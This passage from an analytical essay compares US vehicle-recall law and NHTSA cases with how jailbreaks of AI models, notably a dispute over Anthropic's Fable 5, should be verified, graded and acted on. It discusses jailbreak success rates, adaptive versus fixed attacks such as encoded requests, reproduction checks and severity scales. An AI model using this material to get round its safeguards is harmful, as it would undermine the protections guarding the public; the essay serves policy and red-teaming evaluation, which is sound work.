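If investigators conclude that a safety-related defect exists and the manufacturer still refuses to act, they can present the case to a panel of experts from across NHTSA. If the panel agrees, the agency may give the manufacturer a last chance to offer new data before it sends a recall request letter. The letter is only a request, and the law does not require NHTSA to send one.

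The legal process begins when NHTSA makes an initial decision that the product contains a safety-related defect. The agency must notify the manufacturer immediately and give it a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. Other interested people can also comment. NHTSA may make a final decision only after these steps. If it still finds a defect, by statute it "shall order" a recall, so it cannot let the company off with a warning. NHTSA's published time targets stop at the engineering analysis, so a manufacturer cannot predict how long these last steps will take.

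The manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal district court, and the government can sue to enforce it. In either case, NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and relates to safety. While the case is pending, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to write to owners about the alleged defect. *49 U.S.C. § 30121*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the letter to describe NHTSA's reasons and state that the manufacturer is contesting them.

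### Voluntary, influenced and ordered recalls

Very few disputes get that far. Manufacturers began 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in the United States in 2025, according to *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. In 88% of them, NHTSA had no involvement before the company decided to act. The other 12%, roughly 120, followed an NHTSA investigation, but NHTSA ordered none of them. The agency calls these "influenced" recalls.

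The 88% probably overstates how often companies act on their own. NHTSA defines an influenced recall as one that a manufacturer starts at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. But NHTSA also meets regularly with manufacturers to review safety data, and it credits these meetings with many recalls that came before any formal investigation. A recall prompted by such a meeting could therefore count as uninfluenced. NHTSA cites these meetings as a main reason why investigations fell in the years before 2020 while recalls rose.

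Sidley notes that even after NHTSA has published an initial decision, the usual result has been a voluntary recall or some other settlement. A manufacturer's duties to owners are the same whether it acts voluntarily or under an order, so one that expects to lose gains little from fighting except delay. Manufacturers probably agree to many recalls because NHTSA could order them.

### The exception: DTN air bag inflators

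On 16 June 2023 NHTSA received a complaint that an air bag had killed the driver of a 2020 Chevrolet Malibu. The air bag's inflator, the metal device that generates the gas, had burst and thrown fragments at the driver. The inflator was a replacement for the original. By July 2024 the agency knew of four more such ruptures in Malibus. Repairers had fitted most of these inflators after an earlier crash, and the inflators were probably illegal imports.

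At first NHTSA could not tell who had made all the substandard replacement inflators it warned about in 2024. It then learned of three more fatal ruptures between March and October 2025. Photographs of those parts showed the marking "DTN60DB", which pointed to a Chinese company, Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, or DTN. Investigators re-examined fragments from the earlier crashes and found the same marking.

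On 21 October 2025 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, skipping the preliminary evaluation. By then, eight crashes had killed six drivers and severely injured two. The agency sent DTN questions in December and received some answers in February 2026. DTN did not respond to a second set, due on 23 March. Meanwhile, four more drivers had died, bringing the total to twelve known ruptures, ten deaths and two severe injuries.

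NHTSA's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026) followed on 2 April. The agency sent no recall request letter first and held no public hearing. It allowed 15 days for written comments, citing the danger of death or severe injury. The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 6 April, so anyone who first saw it there had 11 days to comment. The decision did not identify why the inflators burst. NHTSA relied on an old appeals court ruling that it does not need to find a failure's root cause.

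DTN objected that nobody had proved the inflators were at fault, since poor installation or another component could have caused the injuries. It also said that the parts were probably counterfeits and that, apart from a sale to a law firm, it had never sold inflators to the US market.

NHTSA answered the first objection with police and autopsy reports in its *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators*, issued on 29 April. One autopsy had found that a cylindrical object marked "DTN60DB" caused a fatal neck wound. NHTSA answered the second objection by saying that it did not matter who had made the inflators, because the legal question was whether they were defective. But DTN's comment did change the decision. In April's initial version, NHTSA had stated as fact that DTN made the inflators. In the final version, it identifies them by their markings and says only that these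 appear to refer to DTN.

NHTSA could not estimate how many of these inflators were in American cars, so it had no failure rate. It pointed out instead that every one known to have been in a crash had ruptured. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone would check the markings on an inflator that had worked properly, so successful deployments would mostly go unrecorded. The case did not depend on this point, since twelve ruptures of a part meant to save the driver's life are hard to call a reasonable risk, however many inflators were in use.

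The order bans anyone from selling or importing the inflators, or any air bag module containing one. It also requires every manufacturer, which under this law includes importers, to conduct a recall and to file a defect report within five business days of learning of the order. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Bans Chinese DTN Air Bag Inflators in First Vehicle Equipment Ban* (2026) described the order as the first equipment ban in more than two decades.

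The order does very little for people who already have one of these inflators. NHTSA's *What to Know* says a traditional recall is unlikely because no list of affected vehicles exists and the importers are unknown. It advises owners not to drive until they have replaced the part, and they have to pay for the inspection and the replacement. In an ordinary voluntary recall, they would have received a letter and a free repair.

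NHTSA took just over six months from the engineering analysis to the final order. The final order came 27 days after the initial decision and almost three years after the first complaint. The six months may be a poor guide to other cases. Sidley suggests the agency could move fast partly because DTN was unlikely to mount much of a legal challenge in the United States. Each of the two DTN decisions was just over 3,000 words, while NHTSA's 2024 supplemental initial decision in another inflator dispute, which was still pending when Sidley wrote, ran to more than 21,000.

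Although ten people had died and the agency was clearly in a hurry, DTN received a written decision and had 15 days to answer it, and the public could read the evidence. Anthropic's side says the company had 90 minutes and received nothing in writing.

### The General Motors ignition switch

NHTSA's worst known failure of recent decades happened before any investigation began. In several General Motors (GM) models, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

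NHTSA had been receiving reports of the defect since 2003, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). In September 2003 a Saturn Ion driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee touched the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In 2005 a Cobalt owner wrote to the agency, identifying the ignition switch as the cause and calling it a recall issue "if there ever was one".

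The best chance came in June 2007, when GM gave NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash. The trooper had concluded that the switch had probably moved and prevented the air bags from deploying, and he had found similar complaints on NHTSA's website. Two of the agency's staff reviewed the report, but neither recorded his conclusion.

In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A senior NHTSA official wrote that it looked like one "we want to jump on". At a panel meeting that November, the defects office declined to investigate and did not document why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the air bags worked. Its members thought the bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. They asked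 for the problem to be monitored, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the monitoring.

The office considered the problem again in 2010 and dropped it because the rate of complaints was falling. In 2012 GM began sending its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's analysis software could not read. The auditors identified 13 field reports from the next two years that may have related to the switch. NHTSA staff had read only one of them before the recall, and noticed only after the recall that the software had skipped the others.

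The auditors put most of this down to ordinary weaknesses in how the office worked:

- One employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day, alongside other duties, and set aside roughly 90% of them.
- Three of the screeners who handled air bag cases had no training in air bags, and staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics.
- Managers disagreed about how much evidence a proposal needed. One wanted screeners to find the root cause, while the director thought that unnecessary.
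- The office preferred cases likely to end in a recall, partly because an investigation that came to nothing might cost it credibility with manufacturers.

Manufacturers contributed to the problem. NHTSA relied on what its director called the "honor system" for early-warning data and had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. GM had reported that the Wisconsin crash involved none of the listed vehicle components, although the trooper's report in the same file named the ignition switch and the air bags. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew.

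The trooper's report is the part of this history most relevant to jailbreaks. It gave NHTSA the explanation for the defect seven years before the recall, but the people who read it did not understand the system well enough to recognise it. A government office that collected jailbreak reports could easily fail in the same way, and it could also treat a harmless report as an emergency.

NHTSA has since reorganised its defects office and increased the staff in its main divisions from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the average number of preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses it opened each year hardly changed. In 2023 the DOT Office of Inspector General still found that 41% of the records of potential defects lacked a priority score, including some about fires and fuel leaks. NHTSA agreed with most of the Inspector General's recommendations, but objected that incomplete files and missed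 internal deadlines do not prove that it failed to protect drivers.

Better statistical analysis might have revealed the GM defect earlier. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, ran old NHTSA complaints through a program that looks for unusual increases in complaints about one component of one model. It produced warnings for 19 of the 24 recalled GM vehicles, on average more than seven years before the recall. Most of the warnings date from 2001 to 2007, when GM already knew about the defect but had not acted on it.

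The researchers knew which defect they were looking for, but an investigator in 2005 would not have known. According to Damavandi and Astvansh, if NHTSA opens a case too early, it may waste scarce staff time or push a company into a premature recall, but if it waits, people keep driving the cars. Jones and colleagues' program found 15,490 unusual increases in three decades of NHTSA complaints, or around 500 a year, and many never led to a recall. NHTSA opened 38 investigations in the year to March 2026.

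## How much evidence should be required before acting

NHTSA can lose in court if it acts on too little evidence. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, largely settled how much is enough in three cases between the government and General Motors, which lawyers call Wheels, Pitman Arms and X-cars.

### Three cases against General Motors

In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes collapsed. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. It argued that a large number of failures amounted to a defect, whatever the cause. GM replied that owners had overloaded the trucks, often with heavy campers, and that only failures within the specified weight limits should count.

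In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the Wheels case, the judges held that a vehicle is defective if it fails a significant number of times in ordinary use, including misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. GM's lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The number of failures need only be more than trivial to count as significant. A court should consider the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

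The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke. Once it had shown enough failures that age and wear did not explain, GM could avoid liability only by proving that the owners' misuse was gross and unforeseeable. The judges sent the case back for a trial on that point, because some owners had carried far more than the trucks' rated load. GM also argued that it had already sent letters warning owners not to overload the trucks. The judges rejected this defence because GM had blamed the load in those letters and never admitted that the wheel was defective.

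Pitman Arms concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. When the part broke, the driver could no longer steer. GM accepted that the part was defective but denied that it posed an unreasonable risk, because it broke only under heavy strain at low speed, typically while parking. GM's expert predicted that the 40,000 or so cars still on the road would cause one disabling injury and one lesser injury in their remaining years, with less than a 1% chance of a death. The trial judge ruled for GM.

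The appeals court reversed that ruling in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for models from neighbouring years. Arms had broken while people were driving, and when an arm breaks, the driver loses control of the car. The court held that these undisputed facts proved an unreasonable risk, although GM had pointed out that nobody had reported an injury.

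Judge Leventhal, who wrote the Wheels opinion, dissented in part. He thought GM should have a new trial to try to show that the failures were harmless, but he was unimpressed by its evidence. GM had known early on that unusually many arms were failing and could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when they failed, but it relied on how few customers had complained. Leventhal added that if the cars had been nearly new, the government could have won "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". A partial dissent does not bind later courts, but the majority agreed with much of it and NHTSA still quotes it.

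The government lost the X-cars case. It claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early when the driver braked, which made the cars spin. By 1985 NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints, and twelve drivers testified at the trial. But any car can skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery enough road, so a skid does not show that the brakes are defective. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 competing cars, and no test reproduced what the drivers had described. The X-cars braked as well as their competitors or better.

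In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial judge accepted that a non-trivial number of failures obliges the manufacturer to answer the government's case, but found that the government had proved complaints, not failures. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). It reasoned that a driver in a skid cannot tell whether the brakes, the road or the driver's own foot caused it, though it did not say that complaints can never prove a defect. Publicity had also inflated the number of complaints. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film clip of an X-car spinning out of control, which about 53 million people saw. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

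### Seven ruptures in 51 million air bag inflators

None of these cases settled what to do about a part that almost never fails but can kill when it does. NHTSA has struggled with that question since July 2015, when it began investigating inflators designed by ARC Automotive. It set out its case in the Federal Register (2024). About 51 million of the inflators are in some 49 million American vehicles. Seven had burst in the United States, killing one driver and injuring at least seven people. Four more had burst abroad, killing another driver.

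An air bag inflator does nothing until a crash sets it off, so the rupture risk should be measured per deployment rather than per inflator installed. Seven ruptures among 51 million installed inflators is about one in 7 million. NHTSA instead divided by the number that had deployed, which it estimated at 1.35 million, and got a rate of one in 192,829. It had earlier estimated 2.6 million deployments, so the revision almost doubled the estimated risk without a single new rupture. The rate is also uncertain because there were so few ruptures. A standard 95% interval runs from about one in 480,000 deployments to one in 94,000.

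ARC called the ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" and said that small recalls had already dealt with them. Some manufacturers also relied on a test in which investigators fired 918 inflators taken from salvage yards and none burst. NHTSA replied that most of these had been made between 2001 and 2004 and that five more inflators had burst on American roads since the test programme began. The sample was also too small. If NHTSA's rupture rate is right, 918 firings had less than half of one per cent chance of producing a rupture, so the test would almost certainly have found none whether or not the inflators were defective.

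The manufacturers had a better argument about which inflators belong in the same group. NHTSA treated all 51 million alike because ARC and Delphi, which made about 11 million of them under licence, used the same welding process. That process can leave debris that blocks the gas outlet, so pressure builds until the inflator bursts. After ARC began checking for debris with an automated camera, it rejected 195,166 inflators in under six years. NHTSA also counted at least 23 ruptures in ARC's factory tests that looked like those on the road.

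But the five most recent American ruptures all involved inflators from ARC's plant in Reynosa, Mexico, and none of the confirmed ruptures involved a Delphi inflator. If Reynosa's inflators are riskier than the rest, the figure of one in 192,829 is too low for drivers who have them and too high for others. Seven ruptures are too few to tell whether they are riskier. Even if Delphi's inflators were equally dangerous and had deployed in proportion to their numbers, there would be nearly a one in five chance that none of the American ruptures involved one.

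NHTSA argued that it did not need a higher rate because drivers get no warning of a rupture and can do nothing about it, and because other companies' inflators hardly ever rupture. After setting aside imitation parts, a damaged unit and foreign cases, the agency found one comparable American rupture of another company's inflator. It did not divide that number by the other companies' deployments, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also cited a 1977 ruling about carburettors that caused engine fires, in which the court said the law exists to prevent serious injuries before they occur.

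Claims Journal (2024) reported that in December 2024, after reading comments about manufacturing differences between plants, the agency said "further investigation is warranted". Fortune (2024) described this as backing away from the recall. When Sidley wrote about the DTN order of April 2026, the agency had been investigating ARC for almost eleven years without reaching a final decision, although nobody disputes that a bursting inflator can kill.

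### What carries over to jailbreaks

The Wheels rule on foreseeable misuse suits AI well. A developer cannot answer a jailbreak report by saying that the user broke its terms of service, because it built the safeguards for users who break those terms. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who test AI safeguards, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too.

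The other half of the rule does not carry over to AI, where the main worry is the handful of people who would try something unusual. The D.C. Circuit said GM did not have to plan for a truck loaded to 12,000 pounds, even though a handful of owners among more than 300,000 might try it. An AI developer could reasonably call an attack unforeseeable if it depended on stolen credentials or on altering the model itself, but not just because very few people would attempt it.

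The dispute in Pitman Arms resembles the usual one between an AI developer and its critics, in which both sides accept that the safeguard failed but disagree about whether the failure matters. Leventhal's complaint about GM applies here too. A developer should check for misuse of a jailbreak before saying there has been none, and it can do so more easily than a carmaker can. For instance, once Anthropic knows a jailbreak technique, it can search the past 30 days of Fable conversations for uses of that technique.

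Screenshots of jailbreaks have the same weakness as the X-car complaints about skidding. The person who posts one may be honest and still not know which safeguard failed or whether the answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. News coverage will prompt more such reports without making any of them stronger evidence. But a jailbreak is easier to check than a skid, because someone else can usually try the same prompt within minutes. Officials therefore have less excuse for acting before anybody has checked.

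Failure rates from product safety are a poor guide to AI exploits, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it again, sell it or post it. Nobody can choose to be in the one crash in 192,829 where an airbag inflator bursts, or learn from seven ruptures how to cause an eighth. Suppose testers try a million different prompts and only one works, but it works every time. The average success rate is one in a million, but for anyone who has that prompt it is 100%. A single demonstration that others can repeat may therefore matter more than a low average.

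An unreliable jailbreak prompt can still be useful to an attacker. An AI model's answers vary, so the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a prompt works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to detect the attack through monitoring, so reliability still affects how dangerous a jailbreak is.

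### What 300 failed attempts prove

Developers often report that testers tried many times and failed. Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after no successes is three divided by the number of trials.

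A limit of 1% on the success rate is not very reassuring for a model with hundreds of millions of users. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no successes.

The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. This is roughly true when a developer checks a patch by repeating one fixed prompt on fresh accounts, but not when an attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt. The attacker's 300th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, partly because the attacker has learned from the failures. Trials can also be too similar to count separately. A team that writes 300 variations on a single idea may have tested little more than that idea.

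Franco tested Anthropic's models with fixed and adaptive automated attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, worked on Fable 5 in 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts. An adaptive attack, which revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 5% of 7,826 harmful requests. Each adaptive attempt could include many prompts, so the two figures do not compare single messages. But real attackers can also send many messages, and a test that allows only one mostly measures resistance to people who give up after the first. For adaptive attacks, hours of skilled work or money spent are better measures of effort than the number of prompts.

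Apparent successes also need checking. A panel of five other AI models rejected 40% to 70% of the successes that Franco's attack software flagged against Fable 5, depending on the type of attack.

### A ladder of evidence

The three possible responses differ greatly in how much they harm innocent users, so they should not all require the same evidence. The table shows one way to match each response to the evidence.

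| Evidence | What it establishes | Strongest response it normally justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claim | Someone says there is a way past the safeguards | Investigating, saving logs and contacting the finder |
| Demonstration seen | The method worked at least once for the people who found it | A partial mitigation aimed at the reported technique |
| Independent reproduction | The method works for other people | A broader partial mitigation, or a targeted restriction on the affected function |
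| Reproduction across tasks and accounts | The method reaches well beyond the original example | A targeted restriction on a whole field, such as security work; full withdrawal if the danger is grave and nothing narrower would contain it |
| Evidence of use in attacks | People are exploiting the method now | Immediate action against the accounts involved; full withdrawal only under the same conditions |

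"Reproduction" has to mean something definite for this to work. A second team should start from written instructions, use its own accounts and record every attempt, including the failures. It should also make these checks:

- **Which model answered.** An alarming answer may come from Fable 5's weaker fallback model after the safeguard has worked.
- **What happens without the technique.** If the model answers the plain request anyway, nobody has bypassed anything.
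- **What the account may do.** Some vetted security customers have looser safeguards, and a result from one of their accounts may not apply to the public.
- **Whether the output is right.** An expert should check it, because a model can write a convincing exploit that does not run.

To show that a method works across tasks, the second team should choose the new tasks. Otherwise the finder may present only the cases that worked.

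Independent reproduction is harder to get than it should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons through programmes that bind participants to secrecy, so a finder cannot freely share the method with a second team. Developers also judge the severity of the reports themselves, and they have a clear interest in playing them down. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such secrecy agreement and lets finders send the same report to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to receive and grade all reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they know the problem first-hand but also work in the field that such a body would expand.

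Under the ladder, some cases would have required more action and others less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. Even an unverified claim of that kind should lead someone to run the prompt. In the Fable 5 case, the public record on 12 June supported a demonstration on a few tasks, and perhaps a reproduction if the NSA ran the method itself. That would ordinarily justify a patch or a limit on security work, but the government's order led to a full withdrawal.

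Evidence of attacks is at the top of the ladder, but it does not always come last. A developer may find in its logs that criminals are using a technique before any researcher has reported it. Such evidence also does not show that the technique is dangerous, because criminals try things that do not help them much. The ladder measures how sure anyone can be that a jailbreak is real and how far it reaches. Someone still has to judge how bad the results would be, including whether other models would give the same help.

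### Acting before the checks are finished

If a jailbreak might help someone make a biological weapon, it would be unreasonable to wait for evidence of an attack before acting. The more severe the possible harm, the less evidence is needed to justify a restriction. Let *p* be the probability that a report of the jailbreak is right, *H* the harm expected while the report is being checked if it is right and nobody acts, and *C* the losses a restriction would cause over the same period. If the restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is a hundred times *C*, any probability above 1% is enough.

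Taken literally, this rule would be easy to abuse. Anyone could take a model offline by posting a frightening screenshot, and a government that acted on every 1% chance would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Companies would soon have good reason to dismiss its emergencies as false alarms. An emergency restriction should therefore require at least a demonstration that someone other than the finder has seen, and that produces the dangerous material or something close to it. Getting past a filter to find a few minor, already known software flaws would not be enough.

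The restriction should also end on a fixed date unless the evidence improves. UK AISI developed its own jailbreak of Fable 5 within days, so a second team should rarely need more than a few days to repeat a documented method. Vehicle investigations are a poor guide to this timing. If the second team fails, access should be restored. If it succeeds, the burden could shift to the developer, as it did to the manufacturer in Wheels, to show that the results are harmless or that a narrower measure would contain them.

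*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that the government first disclose the jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a set period to fix the safeguards and verify the fix. Regulators would escalate only if that failed. This would suit most reports, and it would have given Anthropic the details of the security concern that, by its account, the government's letter left out. But the model stays exposed while the company works, which matters if attackers already have the method. Maldonado makes an exception for "a credible risk of catastrophic harm" but does not say what would make a risk credible. A workable test would be a witnessed demonstration of the dangerous output, with a deadline for someone else to repeat it.

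## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A second team can confirm that a jailbreak works without showing how much harm it could do. A developer that wants to patch trivial jailbreaks routinely and withdraw a model only over dangerous ones needs a way to tell them apart. NHTSA has ranked vehicle defects by how serious they are for years. AI developers had no agreed scale when the Fable 5 dispute began, and the scales proposed since then are still drafts.

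### How NHTSA ranks a possible defect

Screeners use separate risk matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering. NHTSA has published a generic matrix as an example. Its rows combine the likely injury with whether a typical driver would notice the fault in time from, for example, a warning light or a strange noise. Its columns show how often the fault occurs, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Severity level | Warning to the driver | Injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
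|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Poor or none | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Poor or none | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 3 | Good or reasonable | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Good or reasonable | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1 | Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

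A steering joint that can separate without warning is severity level 5, so it is yellow at the lowest frequency level and red at every other. A brake fault that could cause a moderate injury, but turns on a warning light well beforehand, is severity level 2 and stays green until frequency level 4. Warning matters so much that a hidden fault that causes moderate injuries ranks above one that can kill but gives the driver notice. The matrix only helps staff set priorities, and a red square does not establish a legal defect.

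The colours match the sum of the severity and frequency levels, although NHTSA does not present them that way. A total of 5 or less is green, 6 is yellow and 7 or more is red.

Recalls over flaws that attackers could exploit have not always depended on how often harm has occurred. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, though the company knew of no such attack on a customer. NHTSA (2016) took the view that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a safety-related defect if it poses an unreasonable risk, and said its concern extended to risks that are still "emerging or contingent". A scale for grading jailbreaks therefore needs criteria other than past incidents.

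### Petitions that a defect is inconsequential

A carmaker can also admit a defect but argue that it is too trivial for a recall. Under Part 556 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations, it has 30 days to petition NHTSA to find the defect, or a failure to meet a safety standard, "inconsequential" to safety. NHTSA publishes the petition, takes public comments and then decides. If it agrees, the company does not have to notify owners or repair anything. Successful petitions often concern labels, such as a misprint on the side of a tyre that does not affect how anyone uses the tyre.

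General Motors tried this with a much more serious problem. Air bag inflators made by Takata had burst and killed people in other manufacturers' cars. From November 2016, GM filed a series of petitions arguing that the Takata inflators in its large pickup trucks and SUVs had a different design and that none had burst in a crash. NHTSA rejected the petitions in November 2020, and GM had to recall about 5.9 million vehicles.

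In these cases NHTSA usually considers whether the part would leave someone at significantly greater risk than a sound one would, in the kind of crash it is meant for. It gives little weight to how few people are likely to face that risk. Anthropic made much the same argument as a carmaker with such a petition when it classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks as minor, except that no outside body had to agree.

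### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned to use, and is working on the draft with its Project Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when someone bypasses a model's restrictions. Two of its four axes describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon that could become a real attack.

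Capability gain, scored from 0 to 4, is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. Anthropic reserves a 4 for output that would have severe consequences if misused and that either matches the work of an expert in the field or speeds experts up significantly. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the parts that work has gained less.

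Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is also more likely to work for every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill here is in using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that yields expert-level exploits, but only after a specialist has spent days prompting the model, would score high on capability gain and low on ease. One that anybody could paste into a chat window to get textbook scripts would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

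Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. These rules conflict when a trusted researcher privately reports a technique that is easy to find. Amazon's technique may have been such a case, since Anthropic told officials it was fairly simple. Ease of discovery should then decide the score, because others can find the technique even if the first finder keeps it confidential.

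The grading then goes as follows:

1. The grader scores capability gain. If it is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise the grader scores the other three axes and adds up all four.
3. The total gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 through Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2) and High (CJS-3) to Critical (CJS-4).
4. The grader may raise this level if the scores seem to understate the risk, but may never lower it.

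Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be sixteen times as serious as a CJS-2. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's level: one output may be dangerous enough by itself, the developer may be unable to fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak may be worse when combined with others that remain open.

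CJS grades methods of getting past the safeguards, while Anthropic sorts the requests themselves into four categories of cyber use, from prohibited to benign. It sorts them mainly by whether attackers or defenders gain more from an answer. Some prohibited activities, such as hiding from security software, are also regular practice for defenders, but Anthropic blocks these activities because they are so common in real attacks. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it and low-risk if they can, so a request can move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

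A jailbreak can therefore get a model to do something prohibited and still be rated CJS-0. For example, an attacker gains nothing from a script for knocking a website offline if free ones on the internet work at least as well.

The weakness of stopping at zero is that the result depends heavily on what the testers tried. Suppose a researcher uses a new technique to find ten easy flaws that every other model also finds. Capability gain is 0, so the scoring ends before anyone considers breadth, even though the same technique might have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. The disagreement over Amazon's report in June was close to this. A score of 0 should require that a capable tester has also tried the technique on hard tasks and got only what other tools would provide.

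### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records what a program does. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what attackers could already do without it. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, they would have had an undefended way into a large part of the world's computers. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak with the same output would have a capability gain of 0 and be graded CJS-0.

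In the 2021 case, a grader might have to use the discretion to raise the level. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, and if its finder kept the technique secret, it would also score 0 for discoverability. The total might then look modest even though the flaw was one of the most dangerous ever found.

The baseline can also change quickly. Log4Shell became public in December 2021, and attackers were exploiting it on a large scale within days. A grade given at the start of that month would have been out of date by the end. Graders should therefore date any CJS level and list the tools and models they used for comparison.

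A level of CJS-0 means only that a particular jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have. The output can still be harmful. With Log4Shell, the baseline moved partly because defenders learned to detect and patch the flaw. It would move just as far if criminals began selling a tool that did the same thing as the jailbreak, and the capability gain would then fall to 0 even though the world had become more dangerous.

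### The CNAS and Frontier Model Forum proposals

CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared, and three of them resemble Anthropic's. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak unblocks, "unlocks" is the danger of the content it produces, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Diffusion is lowest when only a single sophisticated team has the jailbreak. It is higher when less capable groups share methods, higher still when anyone can read the technique online, and highest when anyone can read the exact prompt there.

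The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in CJS. It records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This matters for cyber attacks, which can take many steps. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer before the safeguards recover may be little help to someone who needs the model to move through a company's network. A low depth rating may not last, however, as UK AISI showed when it quickly extended its Fable 5 jailbreak.

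| | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across fields |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | A judgement, with no score |
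| Who grades | Anthropic, for reports about Fable 5 | CAISI and the NSA |

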